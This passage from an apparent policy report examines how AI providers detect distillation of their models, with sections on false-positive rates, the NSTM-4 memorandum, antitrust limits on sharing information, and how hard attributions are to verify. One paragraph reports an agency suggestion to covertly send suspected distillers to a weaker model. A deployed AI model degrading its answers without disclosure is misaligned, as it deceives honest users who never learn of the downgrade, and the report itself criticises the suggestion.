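Even an accurate test would flag many honest clients, because most clients are honest. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, and a test catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of the others. It flags 990 distillers and 9,990 honest accounts, so only about one in eleven flagged accounts belongs to a distiller. Combining several independent signs would reduce the false alarms.

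The agencies suggest that providers could send suspected distillers to a less capable model without telling them. An honest customer flagged by mistake would then pay for worse answers and might never find out. In Karchmer's terms, the defence would not be complete. If the provider refused openly instead, the customer could at least complain.

### NSTM-4

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. It committed the government to share information with US AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). In June, the president directed officials in a memorandum to work with companies on protecting models from copying (Government Executive, 2026). The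 three agencies' advisory followed in September, but by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation.

American AI companies share little information on distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The article recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance like their 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks.

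### What outsiders can check

To judge a provider's defence, an outsider would need to know how many honest clients it turned away and how many distillers it missed. Anthropic's February announcement includes neither number, and a provider cannot know exactly how many distillers it missed. Anthropic published much larger counts in September, which could mean that the campaigns had grown, that detection had improved, or both.

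The attributions are also hard to check. Just Security wrote in spring 2026 that the debate had rested on disclosures by the companies whose models were copied. Lin reports that Moonshot credited Kimi K3's gains to architectural changes and denied that they came from distillation.

In their advisory, the agencies went further than the companies and assessed that distillation was the core of the accused developers' strategy. They listed American models that they said DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

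Some evidence comes from sources other than providers or governments accusing a rival. In November, The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported that Reuters had reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from research into industry. The documents describe researchers using American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems, and companies building software to automate the process. This supports the claim that distillation is common, but it does not confirm the number of exchanges in any campaign or show that a provider's detection system identified the right client.
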